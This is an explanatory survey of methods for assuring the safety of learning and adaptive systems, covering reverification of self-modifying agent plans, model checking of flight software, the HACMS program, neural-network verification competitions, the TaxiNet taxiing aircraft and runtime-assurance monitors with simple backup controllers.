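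The method assumes that the agent knows everything relevant about its world, that nothing but the agent changes that world, and that every action has fully predictable effects. Weld and Etzioni thought the most important open problem was weakening these assumptions. They also doubted that the inaction clause of Asimov's law would be easy to formalize, because an agent might neglect its work to keep looking for dangers it could prevent.

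Their agent made plans but did not learn. Gordon took the kind of concrete rule they had in mind, such as "never delete a user's file," and asked whether it would still hold after an agent changed its own plan.

### Checking the plan after every change

Each of Gordon's agents follows a plan in the form of a *finite-state automaton*, which lists states, the actions available in each state, and the state that comes next. The plan doesn't specify which available action the agent will choose, so it satisfies a rule only if every sequence of actions it allows satisfies that rule.

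A designer can write the first plan, or an evolutionary algorithm can produce it by randomly altering candidate plans in simulation and keeping the better ones. Before deployment, developers verify the plan by *model checking*, an automatic search of all states of a finite model for violations of the specification. Once deployed, the agent keeps one plan and makes one small change at a time. Each change is followed by *reverification*, which means checking a system against its specification again after it has changed itself. If the new plan fails, the checker produces a sequence of actions that violates the specification, and the agent either repairs the plan or tries a different change. Gordon left methods of repair to future research.

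A small rover plan shows what can happen. The rover starts in the driving state.

| State | Action | Next state |
|---|---|---|
| Driving | Drive | Driving |
| Driving | Stop | Sampling |
| Sampling | Drill | Sending |
| Sampling | Photograph | Sending |
| Sending | Transmit | Driving |
| Service | Detach drill | Driving |

The service state is left over from workshop tests, and no action leads to it. Under the specification, the rover must never detach its drill, and whenever it drills, it must eventually transmit. Gordon calls a "never" rule an *Invariance* property and an "eventually" rule a *Response* property.

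A model checker starts in the driving state and follows every available action. It reaches sampling and sending but not service, so the rover can't detach its drill. Drilling always leads to sending, where the only action is to transmit. The plan therefore satisfies both rules.

If the drill motor wears out and the rover deletes "drill" from the sampling state, it can still take and send photographs, and both rules still hold.

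Suppose instead that the rover learns to take several rock cores before transmitting anything. It changes the plan so that drilling leads back to sampling. It still can't detach its drill, but the plan now allows it to drill forever without transmitting. A real rover would probably stop eventually, but the plan doesn't guarantee it.

A different change makes "photograph" lead to the service state. The rover can now stop, photograph a rock and detach its drill, even though taking a photograph is not dangerous in itself. The checker has to search beyond the altered line of the plan to find this sequence.

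### Changes that are safe in advance

Gordon proved that some types of change preserve a rule in any plan that satisfied it before, so the agent can skip reverification. For deletions the proof is short. Let *L*(*S*) be the set of all endless action sequences that a plan *S* allows, and let *S*′ be the plan after a deletion. Deleting something can't create a new sequence, so

*L*(*S*′) ⊆ *L*(*S*)

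If every sequence in the larger set satisfies a rule, so does every sequence in the smaller one. The result holds for any rule that an engineer can write in temporal logic, a notation for statements about the order of events. Gordon points out that deleting a step between drilling and transmitting can't break the transmission rule.

This guarantee applies only to sequences that go on forever. If the rover deleted "transmit," it would drill, enter the sending state and have nothing left to do. The transmission rule would still hold formally, since no endless sequence passes through a dead end. Gordon assumes that the learning program avoids creating such dead ends.

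Whether an agent obeys a "never" rule depends only on which actions it can reach. Redirecting an action back to the current state, as in the change that let the rover drill repeatedly, makes no new action reachable. Neither does redirecting it to a state that another action already leads to from the current state. Both kinds of change therefore preserve "never" rules, but they can create a loop that postpones a required response forever.

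| Change to a single plan | "Never" rules | "Eventually" rules |
|---|---|---|
| Delete an action or a transition | Safe in advance | Safe in advance |
| Redirect an action to the current state or an existing next state | Safe in advance | Recheck |
| Redirect an action to a new next state | Recheck | Recheck |
| Allow an additional action | Recheck | Recheck |

The only changes safe for both kinds of rule are those that reduce what the agent can do. Such a change is sometimes enough, as when a lander with a broken transmitter deletes the action of transmitting. But an agent that needs a new response to an unforeseen problem will usually have to recheck its plan.

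The results are weaker when several agents each change their own plans. In Gordon's main example, one rover collects samples on a distant part of a planet, a second rover carries them to a lander, and the lander sends data to Earth. The second rover must never deliver samples while the lander is transmitting. Gordon used a model checker to confirm that the three original plans together satisfy this rule.

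The lander's original plan moves it from transmitting to receiving if it transmits while the carrier is picking up samples. Suppose the lander changes this step to stay in the transmitting state. In a single plan, that kind of change is safe for every "never" rule. But Gordon shows that it lets the three machines reach a combined state in which the carrier is ready to deliver and the lander is still in its transmitting state. There the carrier can only deliver, and the lander is free to transmit, so they can break the rule. When agents learn separately, only deletions are still known in advance to be safe.

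### Rechecking only what changed

For the remaining changes, Gordon wrote *incremental* algorithms that reuse the earlier check. The most general one finds the states where the altered action is available and keeps those that the earlier search reached. It restarts the search from those states, following the altered action first and then everything that can come after it. A change can't affect what happens before it, so the algorithm doesn't repeat that part of the search. In the worst case, the whole plan can be reached from the altered action, and the algorithm has to search all of it again.

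Gordon found much faster tests for an agent that adds an action to an existing transition between two states. This change makes no new state reachable, so the test for a "never" rule always gives the right answer by checking only whether the agent can reach the transition's starting state and whether the rule forbids the new action.

The test for an "eventually" rule is more conservative. If every action already on the transition is a required response, such as transmitting, an earlier event may depend on that response, so the new action must be a response too. The new action also must not require a response of its own, as drilling does. The test never approves a bad change but can reject a good one, because the necessary response might come later in the plan.

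To time these methods, Gordon generated random plans for three agents, with 25 or 45 states each and 12 possible joint actions. Three 45-state plans have 91,125 combined states. Each algorithm ran 30 times, six for each of five rules, on a Sun Ultra 10 workstation. The times below are averages for the 45-state plans.

| Change | Rule | Full recheck (seconds) | General incremental method (seconds) | Specialized test (seconds) |
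|---|---|---|---|---|
| One random entry in one agent's plan | Never | 0.21 | 0.0005 | — |
| One random entry in one agent's plan | Eventually | 0.18 | 0.09 | — |
| Additional action in a shared plan | Never | 0.21 | 0.000003 | 0.000002 |
| Additional action in a shared plan | Eventually | 2,870 | 2,424 | 0.000006 |

When agents have separate plans, the checker must also recombine them after each change. Doing that from scratch took 0.19 seconds for the "never" rules and 0.59 seconds for the "eventually" rules. Updating only the affected entries took less than 0.002 seconds in both cases.

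Gordon emphasizes the largest speedup, a factor of about half a billion in the last row. Much of it arises because the full recheck lists every violation and starts an extra search each time it reaches a suspect state. In those runs it found an average of 12,553 violations, while the specialized test only had to answer yes or no. On plans of the same size with no violations, the full search took 0.18 seconds, which is still about 30,000 times as long as the specialized test. The general method's saving in the last row was not statistically significant.

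The fast test for "eventually" rules also raised many false alarms. It rejected 73 percent of the changes, and half of all its verdicts on the 45-state plans were false alarms, so about two out of three rejections were unnecessary. On the 25-state plans, a third of all verdicts were false alarms. Gordon argues that this matters little because an agent can try many other changes in the time a full recheck would take. That is reasonable if many changes would solve the agent's problem, but an agent that needs one particular change may never get approval for it.

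These experiments provide good evidence about speed but much less about whether reverification would catch realistic mistakes. Gordon made the random plans satisfy the rules from the start by removing every forbidden action, or every action that would require a response. None of the later random changes to separate plans caused a violation. Gordon also used the methods on the rover example, reporting significant speedups, and on a board game in which one of two competing agents evolved its strategy.

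### What the method requires

A model checker needs a plan it can search. Gordon's agents have one because their entire behavior is a finite table, and a learning step changes an identifiable entry in it. The learning network on NASA's F-15 has no such table, and one update can slightly alter its response to many different situations. The argument for deletions would still apply if engineers permanently blocked some of a network's outputs, but ordinary training does not do this. Checking a neural network requires different mathematical methods, even when the network is frozen.

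Someone also has to write the rules in terms of actions, which is easy for "never delete a user's file" but not for "do no harm." Gordon describes Asimov's law as too general to implement directly and leaves open which properties would best express it. The rules in the paper also can't include probabilities or deadlines, so a rover satisfies the transmission rule no matter how long after drilling it transmits.

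Even a correct proof covers only what the plan allows. The checker treats "transmit" as an action the lander takes, whether or not a signal reaches Earth. It also assumes that the agents act synchronously and that each correctly observes any actions by other agents that its plan refers to.

Size is another limit, because each additional agent multiplies the number of combined states. Three agents with 25 states each have 15,625 combined states, and ten would have about 95 trillion. Model checkers can sometimes avoid visiting states one by one. Gordon mentions a system with 10¹²⁰ states that researchers had checked by 1994, but notes that many of these shortcuts work only for certain systems and that none were designed for rechecking after learning. Gordon's setup also requires the agents to take turns learning and to send their new plans to the agent with the most computing power, which could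 be difficult if a group of vehicles loses contact in an emergency.

### Later work on safe learning agents

The subject soon had its own symposium, Safe Learning Agents, one of nine that the American Association for Artificial Intelligence ran at Stanford University from 25 to 27 March 2002, according to *2002 AAAI Spring Symposium Series* (2002). The ten paper titles listed in AAAI's *Safe Learning Agents* already covered topics as varied as driver assistance in cars, learning in primates, "social pathologies" of adaptive agents and logic-based learning.

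One of those papers, *User-agent value alignment* (Shapiro and Schachter, 2002), used the phrase "value alignment" 12 years before the first of the founding alignment agendas. Shapiro and Schachter treated the problem as one of delegation, in which a user wants to rely on an artificial agent that has different values and a limited view of the world. They identified conditions necessary for trust between the two and proved that it is always possible to create them.

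Another paper on the list applied Lyapunov methods to reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards. *Lyapunov Design for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Perkins and Barto, 2002), a journal article from the same year, described the approach. An engineer first designs several controllers so that switching among them in any order is safe. The agent then learns when to use each one. The safety guarantee holds whatever the agent learns, so nobody has to recheck it after each update, but the agent can't invent new controllers. Gordon's agents had more freedom but needed reverification.

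Pynadath and Tambe's *Revisiting Asimov's First Law* (2001) responded directly to Weld and Etzioni. Gordon, by then writing as Diana Spears, returned to the subject in a 2006 chapter on assuring the behavior of adaptive agents, which early alignment researchers cited. The chapter appeared in *Agent Technology from a Formal Perspective*, a volume she edited with Rouff, Hinchey and others for a NASA monograph series.

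Other researchers turned to monitoring the agent's behavior instead of proving properties of its plan. In *S-Assess*, Wallace proposed software that uses laboratory validation methods to monitor and constrain the agent while it operates. With this approach, no one has to prove in advance that every sequence of actions is acceptable, but the monitor has to detect a problem in time to stop it.

Research on self-adaptive software, which reconfigures itself as it runs, stayed closer to Gordon's idea. *Using Models at Runtime to Address Assurance for Self Adaptive Systems* (2014) argues that part of the assurance for such software has to happen while it runs, because it changes in response to conditions that arise only then.

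## Proofs for software and neural networks that no longer change

Gordon's agents had to recheck their plans quickly after most changes. If engineers freeze a program before anyone uses it, they need to prove each property only once and can spend years on the proof. Engineers have checked frozen flight software with up to 10³⁷ states and proved some narrow properties of a frozen neural network with 138 million parameters.

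### Model checking against testing

Rockwell Collins, an avionics company, and the University of Minnesota built tools that translate engineers' design diagrams for flight software into the languages of several model checkers. NASA helped pay for the work. In one early project, engineers used the tools to check the software that decides what appears on each cockpit display, including after a component fails. They checked 563 properties and found 98 errors in early versions of the design. By the end of the project, the developers were rerunning the checks after every design change.

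The Air Force's CerTA FCS program used the same tools to compare model checking with testing. Lockheed Martin supplied the adaptive flight software for an unmanned aircraft. The first phase covered only the redundancy management logic, which handles failures among duplicated components. This logic consists almost entirely of true-or-false values and short lists of modes, so it suits a model checker. The largest component of the logic had 6 × 10¹³ states.

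Two teams worked independently from the same requirements. The model-checking team wrote 62 properties and found 12 errors. The testing team spent almost half as much time and found none. The comparison is biased toward model checking because the testers didn't run a comprehensive test program. The errors were also fairly minor. Lockheed Martin rated four at severity 3 and two at severity 4, on a scale where only severities 1 and 2 can affect the safety of flight. Three more concerned requirements that the programmers hadn't yet implemented. But many of the errors arose only when several failures happened in a particular order or almost at once, which tests rarely reproduce. Both teams concluded that model checking was the more cost-effective way to find design errors. Early discovery matters because a defect found in testing costs 15 times as much to fix as one found in design, according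 to Lockheed Martin's *Toward Practical Formal Analysis of Flight Control Systems*.

The second phase, which covered the software that calculates commands for the aircraft's six control surfaces, was harder. This software relies heavily on floating-point arithmetic, which the model checker couldn't handle, so the engineers converted the numbers to integers and lost some precision. Passing the check therefore no longer proved the original design correct, but the engineers could still confirm any error in the original, and they found five. The requirements also applied to the software and the aircraft together, and a model of both was too large to check, so the engineers instead checked that each command stayed within calculated limits. Model checking could prove properties of the on-off logic, but for the control-surface arithmetic it was only a good way to find bugs.

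### Software that resisted attack

DARPA's HACMS program had engineers write new vehicle software along with its proofs, and then had professional hackers attack it. *The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017), written partly by DARPA staff, describes trials on a small quadcopter and on Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter that can carry two pilots but doesn't need them. The attackers had the source code and all the design documents, and they usually had six weeks to work. The program assumed that the hardware worked correctly and that attackers could not physically reach the vehicle.

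| Stage | What the attackers had | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Before the program's changes | Source code and documents | Took control of the quadcopter in flight and crashed its operator's computer |
| Phase 1, quadcopter | Source code and documents | Could not break in |
| Phase 2, quadcopter and helicopter | Also administrator access to one section of the onboard computer | Could disable the camera software in that section but could not disrupt flight |
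| Phase 3, helicopter | Malware loaded by a maintenance worker or hidden in a camera | Could not make the helicopter leave its permitted area |

For the first phase, the engineers rewrote much of the quadcopter's software in Ivory, a language that prevents common memory errors. The software company Galois had designed Ivory for the program. The engineers then proved that the quadcopter's software has no such errors, discards any message that is malformed or unauthenticated, and eventually acts on every valid message it receives. The last guarantee doesn't cover jamming, which stops messages from arriving, and like Gordon's "eventually" rules, it sets no deadline.

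The second phase relied on seL4, a small operating-system core with a proof that it isolates programs from one another. The engineers put the flight-critical code in one section of the computer and unverified camera software in another. When the attackers destroyed the camera software during a quadcopter flight, the vehicle kept flying normally. On the helicopter, the safety pilot noticed no difference in handling with the new code.

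These trials are good evidence that the proofs covered weaknesses that real attackers use. They are much weaker evidence about flight safety in general, because most of the proofs concerned memory, messages and the separation of programs. Software with a badly designed control law could have every proven property and still crash the helicopter.

The proofs also depend on their assumptions. CompCert is a compiler with a proof that the machine code it produces does what the original program specifies. In 2011, researchers testing compilers with random programs still found bugs in CompCert, some in a part that the proof didn't cover and others in the proof's model of the hardware. They found none in the section where every other compiler they tested had bugs.

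Proofs at this level take a lot of work. seL4 has about 10,000 lines of code, and its proof has about 480,000. The developers spent two person-years designing and writing the code, 11 proving it correct and nine more improving their proof tools. Fisher and colleagues therefore recommend proving only the parts that limit the damage when other parts fail. After a change, the computer can rerun the automated parts of a proof and find the places that need repair.

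DARPA reports that parts of the US government and some defense and commercial companies have adopted the program's tools. Fisher writes in *Formal Methods at Scale* that the program's success led to a clause in the John McCain National Defense Authorization Act that directs the Pentagon to study such methods.

### Checking every input to a network

Once its developers freeze it, a neural network is a fixed sequence of arithmetic operations. It has no table of states for a model checker to search, so a network checker instead takes a *box* of inputs, meaning a range for each input number, and a set of acceptable outputs. It tries to determine whether every input in the box gives an output in the set.

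Many networks use the ReLU function, max(0, *z*), which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. A very small ReLU network might have two inputs, two hidden neurons and one output:

*h*₁ = max(0, *x*₁ + *x*₂)

*h*₂ = max(0, *x*₁ − *x*₂)

*y* = *h*₁ + *h*₂

Suppose both inputs lie between −1 and 1, and the specification requires *y* ≤ 2.5. The simplest method tracks the range of each quantity separately. Both *x*₁ + *x*₂ and *x*₁ − *x*₂ lie between −2 and 2, so each hidden neuron lies between 0 and 2, and *y* can't exceed 4. That bound is too loose to prove the specification because it allows both neurons to reach 2 at once. This is impossible, since *h*₁ reaches 2 only if *x*₂ = 1, and *h*₂ only if *x*₂ = −1.

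A better method keeps track of how the neurons depend on the inputs. For *z* between −2 and 2, max(0, *z*) is never above the straight line *z*/2 + 1. Using that line for both neurons gives

*y* ≤ (*x*₁ + *x*₂)/2 + 1 + (*x*₁ − *x*₂)/2 + 1 = *x*₁ + 2 ≤ 3

This is closer, because *x*₂ cancels, but still not enough. The checker can now split the problem according to whether each neuron's input is positive:

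| *x*₁ + *x*₂ | *x*₁ − *x*₂ | Output *y* | Largest possible *y* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | Positive | 2*x*₁ | 2 |
| Positive | Zero or negative | *x*₁ + *x*₂ | 2 |
| Zero or negative | Positive | *x*₁ − *x*₂ | 2 |
| Zero or negative | Zero or negative | 0 | 0 |

The output never exceeds 2, so the specification holds for every input in the box. If the limit had been 1.5, the checker could have returned *x*₁ = *x*₂ = 1 as a counterexample.

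Two neurons give four cases, but 300 could give 2³⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Practical checkers use straight-line bounds to rule out most cases and split into cases only where the bounds are too loose.

### From small networks to large ones

Luca Pulina and Armando Tacchella published an early automatic method in 2010, but it could handle only very small networks. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues published Reluplex, a checker that puts off splitting a neuron into its two cases for as long as possible. They applied it to 45 networks from an experimental version of ACAS Xu, a system that advises aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Each network has 300 neurons and five inputs describing the positions and motions of two aircraft. One rule is that a network must not output "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is directly ahead and approaching.

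The ACAS Xu networks are now a standard test. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) notes that the original checks took from seconds to days, and some never finished. In 2026 three tools answered all 186 ACAS Xu queries within a limit of 116 seconds per query, and many queries took less than three seconds. The tools proved 139 of the properties and found counterexamples to the other 47.

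The competition has also grown. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner et al., 2025) reports eight teams and 16 benchmarks in the main track. The 2026 competition had 13 tools and 24 benchmarks, with 3,373 queries. The winner, α,β-CROWN, answered 3,164 of them, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Stony Brook University's Vibecheck came second with 3,108 answers, none recorded as wrong. Its developers built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming tool.

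The largest network, an image classifier called VGGNet-16, has 138 million parameters, and α,β-CROWN proved all 18 properties in its benchmark. But a network's size is a poor predictor of how hard it is to verify. The same tool proved only 123 of 200 properties for vision transformers, image classifiers with a different design, even though these had fewer than 80,000 parameters. Another tool, ACT, reported proofs of all 200. However, the designers of the vision transformer benchmark had removed most queries with counterexamples, so the benchmark would rarely expose a false proof.

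Developers can train a network to be easier to check, but the network becomes less accurate. In one benchmark, a network sorted small photographs into ten categories with 83.5 percent accuracy. For 66.0 percent of the photographs, its answer was correct and the checker could prove that it would stay correct if each pixel changed by at most 2/255 of the full brightness range. A similar network, checked for changes of up to 8/255, sorted 57.2 percent of the photographs correctly, and the checker could prove that the answer would stay correct for 35.5 percent.

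Checkers can also have bugs. In the 2026 competition, NeuralSAT gave 94 wrong or unsupported answers, nnenum gave 58 and α,β-CROWN gave one. Many checkers also assume exact arithmetic, but a computer rounds numbers when it runs the network, which can change the answer in very close cases. The organizers eventually want to require each checker to produce a proof that another program can check.

### Assured Autonomy and the taxiing aircraft

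DARPA's Assured Autonomy program dealt with whole vehicles. It aimed for what DARPA calls *continual assurance*, in which developers provisionally assure a system's safety at design time, then monitor and update that assurance as the system and its surroundings change. The program's definition of a learning component included components that keep learning during use. DARPA's *Progressing Towards Assuredly Safer Autonomous Systems* (2020) describes three groups of teams in the first phase.

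| Vehicle | Evaluation partner | Research teams | Task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small test aircraft | Boeing | University of California, Berkeley; Collins Aerospace; SGT | Follow the centerline and avoid obstacles while taxiing |
| Polaris MRZR military vehicle | US Army Ground Vehicle Systems Center | HRL Laboratories | Follow a path and steer around obstacles |
| Undersea vehicle | Northrop Grumman | Vanderbilt University; University of Pennsylvania | Inspect structures on the seafloor without a map |

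HRL's team combined computer-checked proofs about mathematical models of the learned components with a monitor that measured how far the real vehicle departed from those models. Vanderbilt developed ALC, a set of tools for designing, training and verifying learned components. DARPA reported significant improvements on land and under water but gave no figures. Galois, the company behind Ivory, also took part, and its *Assured Learning* describes a project to test and verify vehicles with learned controllers.

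Boeing's taxiing aircraft used a network called TaxiNet. *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2023) describes it as a 24-layer network that takes a camera image of the taxiway and estimates the aircraft's distance from the centerline and its heading error. A separate controller uses these estimates to steer. In *Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems* (2020), the safety requirement is that the aircraft stay within two meters of the centerline. TaxiNet's developers trained it before use, so the demonstration did not test online learning.

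*Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (Fremont, Chiu and colleagues, 2020) describes how the Berkeley team used a flight simulator to look for failures. The team defined a range of runway scenarios and had its VerifAI software search them for conditions in which the aircraft broke its specification. The software found cases in which the aircraft strayed far from the centerline or left the runway. The team used the results to diagnose the network's faults and retrain it. This kind of search can prove that a network is unsafe, but not that it is safe.

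Darren Cofer, who had worked on Rockwell Collins's earlier model checking, wrote that engineers couldn't yet rely on formal methods to rule out unintended behavior in a learned component. *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Cofer, 2020) describes how Collins Aerospace, the successor to Rockwell Collins, instead put the network under monitors that could order the aircraft to slow down or stop. The monitors estimated the aircraft's position from GPS, conventional image processing and inertial sensors. The Collins team used formal methods for the software that chose among the monitors and decided how to respond. They generated this software from specifications, along with a proof that it was correct.

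To test the design, the team used badly trained networks. One had learned only from images taken in the morning, and the team ran it at four in the afternoon. The monitors intervened and kept the aircraft safe. In tests on the real aircraft, the combined system steered around an obstacle and stopped the aircraft when the camera image was obscured or corrupted.

*Run-Time Assurance for Learning-Based Aircraft Taxiing* (2020), a paper on the demonstration, describes aircraft systems with learned components as "not amenable to verification and certification using current methods." Cofer questioned whether engineers could always design monitors and backups that were easier to verify than the network itself. Sandeep Neema, who managed the program, said the technology needed to scale up, cover more hazards and handle environmental changes better before anyone could deploy it.

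In later work, *Towards Quantification of Assurance for Learning-enabled Components* (2023) develops measures of confidence in the network for use in a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Collins chose collision avoidance as its second-phase problem. *Searching for Optimal Runtime Assurance via Reachability and Reinforcement Learning* (2023) cites a flight test by Cofer and colleagues of a collision-avoidance network with monitors.

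### Boxes of pixels

Network checkers work well on ACAS Xu partly because its inputs are physical quantities. An engineer can write down ranges of distances, angles and speeds, and every combination in those ranges describes two aircraft that could plausibly meet. TaxiNet's inputs are pixels. An engineer would like to prove that the network's estimate is close to one meter for every image the camera could take when the aircraft is one meter left of the centerline. The position and the permitted error are easy to specify, but nobody has a formula for the set of possible images.

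The usual substitute is a box around one photograph, which is the set of images whose color values all stay within a small distance of the original's. In the competition's vision transformer benchmark, that distance is 1/255 of the full range. The box holds an enormous number of images, and nearly all of them look the same as the original to a person. A photograph of the same runway a few hours later falls outside it, because the changed light and shadows alter many pixels by much more than 1/255. A proof for every morning photograph in a training set could therefore leave out the afternoon conditions that Collins used in its test.

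Making the box larger doesn't solve this. If every pixel can be as dark as a shadow or as bright as sunlit paint, the box includes images in which the centerline has vanished or moved. No network could give the right distance for all of them, so the property would be false even for a network that handled every real photograph correctly.

Researchers can also describe changes in the scene instead of changes in pixels. The competition's MetaRoom benchmark uses a detailed three-dimensional model of indoor scenes to calculate how an image changes when the camera moves. Its example ranges are a hundredth of a millimeter of movement and 0.00025 degrees of rotation, far less than a camera moves on a taxiing aircraft.

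*Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* derives the conditions that TaxiNet's estimates must meet for the rest of the system to stay safe, without analyzing images. It uses simplified, discrete-step models of the controller and the aircraft. Engineers still need separate evidence that the network meets those conditions on real images.

Researchers can also train a second network to generate the images. One competition benchmark does this for a controller that taxis an aircraft. The generator takes the aircraft's position and heading, along with two numbers between −0.8 and 0.8 that represent all other variation in the scene. The checker treats the generator and the controller as one network with four inputs. In 2026, nine tools resolved all 60 queries about whether the controller's output stayed close to a simpler approximation. They proved that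 it did in 59 cases and found a counterexample in the other. The proofs cover every image the generator can produce from the chosen inputs, but they cover afternoon shadows only if those images include them.

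## Monitors that hand control to a simple backup

Cofer accepted that the network on Collins Aerospace's taxiing aircraft might still behave unexpectedly, and aimed for an architecture that would keep such behavior from affecting safety. Engineers then need proofs only about the parts around the learning component, and those parts can stay unchanged.

The general form of this idea is *runtime assurance*, in which a monitor can hand control to a trusted backup in time. In *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, a review of the field, Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021) point out that engineers don't have to repeat the safety proof when the untrusted controller changes. This is the main attraction for learning systems. Gordon's agents, by contrast, had to recheck most changes to their plans, and a network checker has to start again when the weights change. With runtime assurance, the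 proof also gets no harder as the untrusted controller grows more complex.

In *A Study on Run Time Assurance for Complex Cyber Physical Systems* (2013), written for the Air Force, Clark, Koutsoukos and colleagues reasoned that engineers may be able to put provable bounds on what adaptive software can do in flight, even though they can't test it exhaustively beforehand. Most of the testing and analysis would then focus on the mechanism that enforces those bounds.

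### From checking a run to rescuing it

The monitor and the backup have separate origins. In *Runtime Assurance Based On Formal Specifications*, Lee, Kannan and colleagues (1999) generated monitors automatically from written specifications. They wanted monitors because complete proofs remained infeasible for real systems, and because a proof about a design doesn't guarantee that the finished code follows the design. The Navy and the Army helped pay for the work.

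In one example, a program controls the gate at a railroad crossing. The specification refers to an event, "train in crossing," but the program stores only a number for the train's position, so the engineer writes a short script that defines the event as a position below 800. The tools then insert code into the program to report every change in the position, and a checker compares the resulting timestamped events against the specification. If the gate must be down whenever a train is in the crossing, the checker can raise an alarm as soon as the program breaks that rule.

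Researchers now call this *runtime verification*. Unlike a model checker, a runtime monitor follows only the current run of the real program, so it is practical for software that is too large to prove correct. However, the alarm may come too late. Lee and colleagues replied that a specification can describe a dangerous condition that calls for a human operator's attention, instead of the accident itself. Despite the paper's title, their framework has no backup controller.

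The backup comes from the *Simplex architecture*, which Lui Sha and others developed at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute in the 1990s. Sha gave its principle in the title of a 2001 article, "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity." His 2008 paper, *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, explains the architecture with two programs that sort a list. One is slow but simple enough to verify, and the other is fast but nobody has managed to verify it. A small verified program lets the fast one rearrange the items but not add, delete or alter any, and then checks that the result is in order. If the fast program makes a mistake or misses its deadline, the slow one sorts the list. The answer is therefore always correct, whether a program or a person does the fast sorting.

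Sorting is an unusually easy case because a computer can check the answer. With a complicated flight controller, it may be impossible to tell whether a single command is the right one. Sha's solution is to let the command through if the simple controller could still stabilize the vehicle afterward. Sha cites the Boeing 777, which has a sophisticated main controller and a secondary one based on control laws from the older 747. Under the main controller, the aircraft should stay within the range of conditions that the secondary one can handle. Crenshaw (2008), in a dissertation supervised by Sha, described Simplex more generally as a way to combine the safety of one algorithm with the features of another.

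In 2002 the contractors Barron Associates and Lockheed Martin developed a similar idea for flight control and named it "run time assurance." John Schierman led much of the later work at Barron, and Matthew Clark managed the program at the Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL). According to an AFRL article, Schierman joined the laboratory after about 20 years as a contractor working mostly on this subject.

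### The parts, in a diving aircraft

Suppose a learning program is flying an aircraft that is sinking toward flat ground at 100 meters per second. A simple routine can level the wings and pull up, which reduces the sink rate by 40 meters per second every second. Handing control to the routine takes half a second.

The learning program is the *untrusted controller*. A human pilot could also fill this role, since the method doesn't depend on how the controller works. The *monitor* uses the aircraft's height and sink rate to calculate whether the backup could still save the aircraft.

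To do this, the monitor needs a *recovery region*, the set of states from which engineers have proved that the backup can keep the system safe. This is smaller than the set of states in which nothing has gone wrong yet. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour, which hasn't hit anything but can no longer avoid doing so. For the aircraft, with sink rate *v* and deceleration *a*, the pull-up uses up a height of

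*v*²/(2*a*) = 100²/80 = 125 meters

so at this sink rate the recovery region begins 125 meters above the ground.

The *switching rule* has to allow for the handover as well. In half a second the aircraft sinks another 50 meters, so the monitor must order the switch at

*vT* + *v*²/(2*a*) = 50 + 125 = 175 meters

where *T* is the reaction time. At twice the sink rate, the switching height would be 600 meters.

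Clark and colleagues state the rule in a form that applies to any vehicle. Let *X*ᴮ be the recovery region, and let *X*ᴬ(*x*, *T*) be the set of all states that the untrusted controller could reach from the current state *x* within the reaction time. The monitor orders a switch as soon as

*X*ᴬ(*x*, *T*) is not entirely inside *X*ᴮ

or as soon as it detects a fault in the untrusted controller. The 175-meter figure assumes that the learning program holds the sink rate steady during the handover. If it could instead steepen the dive by 10 meters per second every second, the aircraft would be sinking at 105 meters per second when the backup took over, and the monitor would have to act at 189 meters. The method therefore does need some knowledge of the untrusted controller, or at least of how far the aircraft's control surfaces let it change the motion in half a second.

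The *backup controller* is the simple, verified controller that takes over, in this case the pull-up routine. Some designers put most of their verification effort into it. Hobbs and colleagues describe an alternative in which the backup doesn't have to be reliable and can even be a neural network. The backup only proposes escape routes, and the monitor checks each proposal and stores the latest one that passes. If the next proposal fails, the vehicle follows the stored route.

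Finally, a *return rule* determines when the untrusted controller regains control. An unlatched system returns control as soon as the danger condition ends. The vehicle may then stay near the edge of the region while control switches rapidly between the two controllers, which wears out actuators and alarms passengers. A latched system waits for a separate condition, such as a set time on the escape route or an operator's approval.

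### The guarantee and what it assumes

The basic theorem concerns a system that moves in discrete steps. Let *F*(*x*, *u*) be the next state after the system receives command *u* in state *x*, and let *R* be a recovery region of allowed states. Suppose the backup always keeps the system in *R* if it starts there. At each step, the monitor calculates *F*(*x*, *u*) for the untrusted controller's proposed command. It passes the command on if the result lies in *R* and otherwise sends the backup's command. Then a system that starts in *R* stays in *R*, whatever the untrusted controller proposes.

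The proof starts with a single step. If the monitor passes the command, the next state is in *R* because the monitor has checked it. If the monitor rejects the command, the backup acts from a state in *R*, so the next state is in *R* by assumption. The same argument applies to every later step. The proof doesn't depend on how the untrusted controller chooses its commands, so the controller can learn during flight.

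The theorem is simple because it assumes answers to the difficult questions. With the switching height fixed at 175 meters, a modest error in any one of four assumptions would crash the diving aircraft.

| Assumption | Error | Sink rate on hitting the ground |
|---|---|---|
| The environment model is right | The pull-up achieves 30 m/s² instead of 40 | 50 m/s |
| The backup takes over on time | The handover takes 1 second instead of 0.5 | 63 m/s |
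| The monitor knows the true state | The altimeter reads 20 meters too high | 40 m/s |
| The untrusted controller can do only so much before the handover | It steepens the dive by 10 m/s² | 34 m/s |

With a deceleration of 30, the aircraft needs 50 + 167, or about 217 meters. If engineers set the switching height at 217 meters to allow for this, and the pull-up works as designed, the aircraft levels off 42 meters above the ground, and the monitor has interrupted a flight that was still safe.

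A monitor that relies on a model of the intact aircraft is least reliable when the aircraft is damaged, which is also when the learning controller is most valuable. If part of a wing is missing, for example, the aircraft may decelerate at a rate the model doesn't account for. The backup may also fly the damaged aircraft worse than the learning controller would.

Hobbs and colleagues describe methods that replace the single model with a range of possible disturbances and require the backup to succeed against all of them. The guarantee then holds for any error within the range, but the recovery region shrinks as the range grows, and someone still has to choose the range.

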